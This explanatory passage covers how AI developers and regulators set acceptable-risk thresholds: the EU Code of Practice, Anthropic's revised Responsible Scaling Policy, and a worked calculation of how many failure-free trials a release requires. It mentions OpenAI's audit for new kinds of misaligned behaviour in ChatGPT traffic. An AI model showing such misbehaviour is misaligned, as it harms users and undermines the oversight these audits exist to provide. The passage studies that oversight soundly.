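The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to define acceptable risk, but lets them choose the level. Under its fourth commitment, signatories specify acceptance criteria for systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models) and use these criteria to decide whether to develop or release a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the risk tiers must be measurable, based on the model's capabilities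 and fixed in advance. Providers therefore can't change them just before a release.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's policy originally specified the safeguards needed at each capability level to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes rules for Risk Reports and their external review. Since April, according to Anthropic, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, can request these reviews and must approve the reviewers.

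These criteria are much less specific than a budget of 1 in 10,000, because a "measurable" criterion can be a pass-or-fail capability test that doesn't estimate how often harm will occur. OpenAI's researchers did set a number in advance for their deployment simulation. They predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic, but that figure reflects what their audit could detect, not how much misbehaviour the company would accept. Kaur, who works for a security company, reviewed nine public safety disclosures from AI developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials.

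Kaur also shows how much the required testing depends on who sets the standard. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Under the rule, the developer releases the model once the odds that it is unsafe fall to 1/L. Suppose the odds start even, an unsafe model fails once in 10,000 responses, and a safe one fails half as often. The developer then needs about 46,000 trials without a failure if L = 10, and about 92,000 if L = 100. A developer that profits from an early release and bears only part of the harm has a reason to choose a smaller L, which is a good argument for having someone outside the company set L or at least review it.
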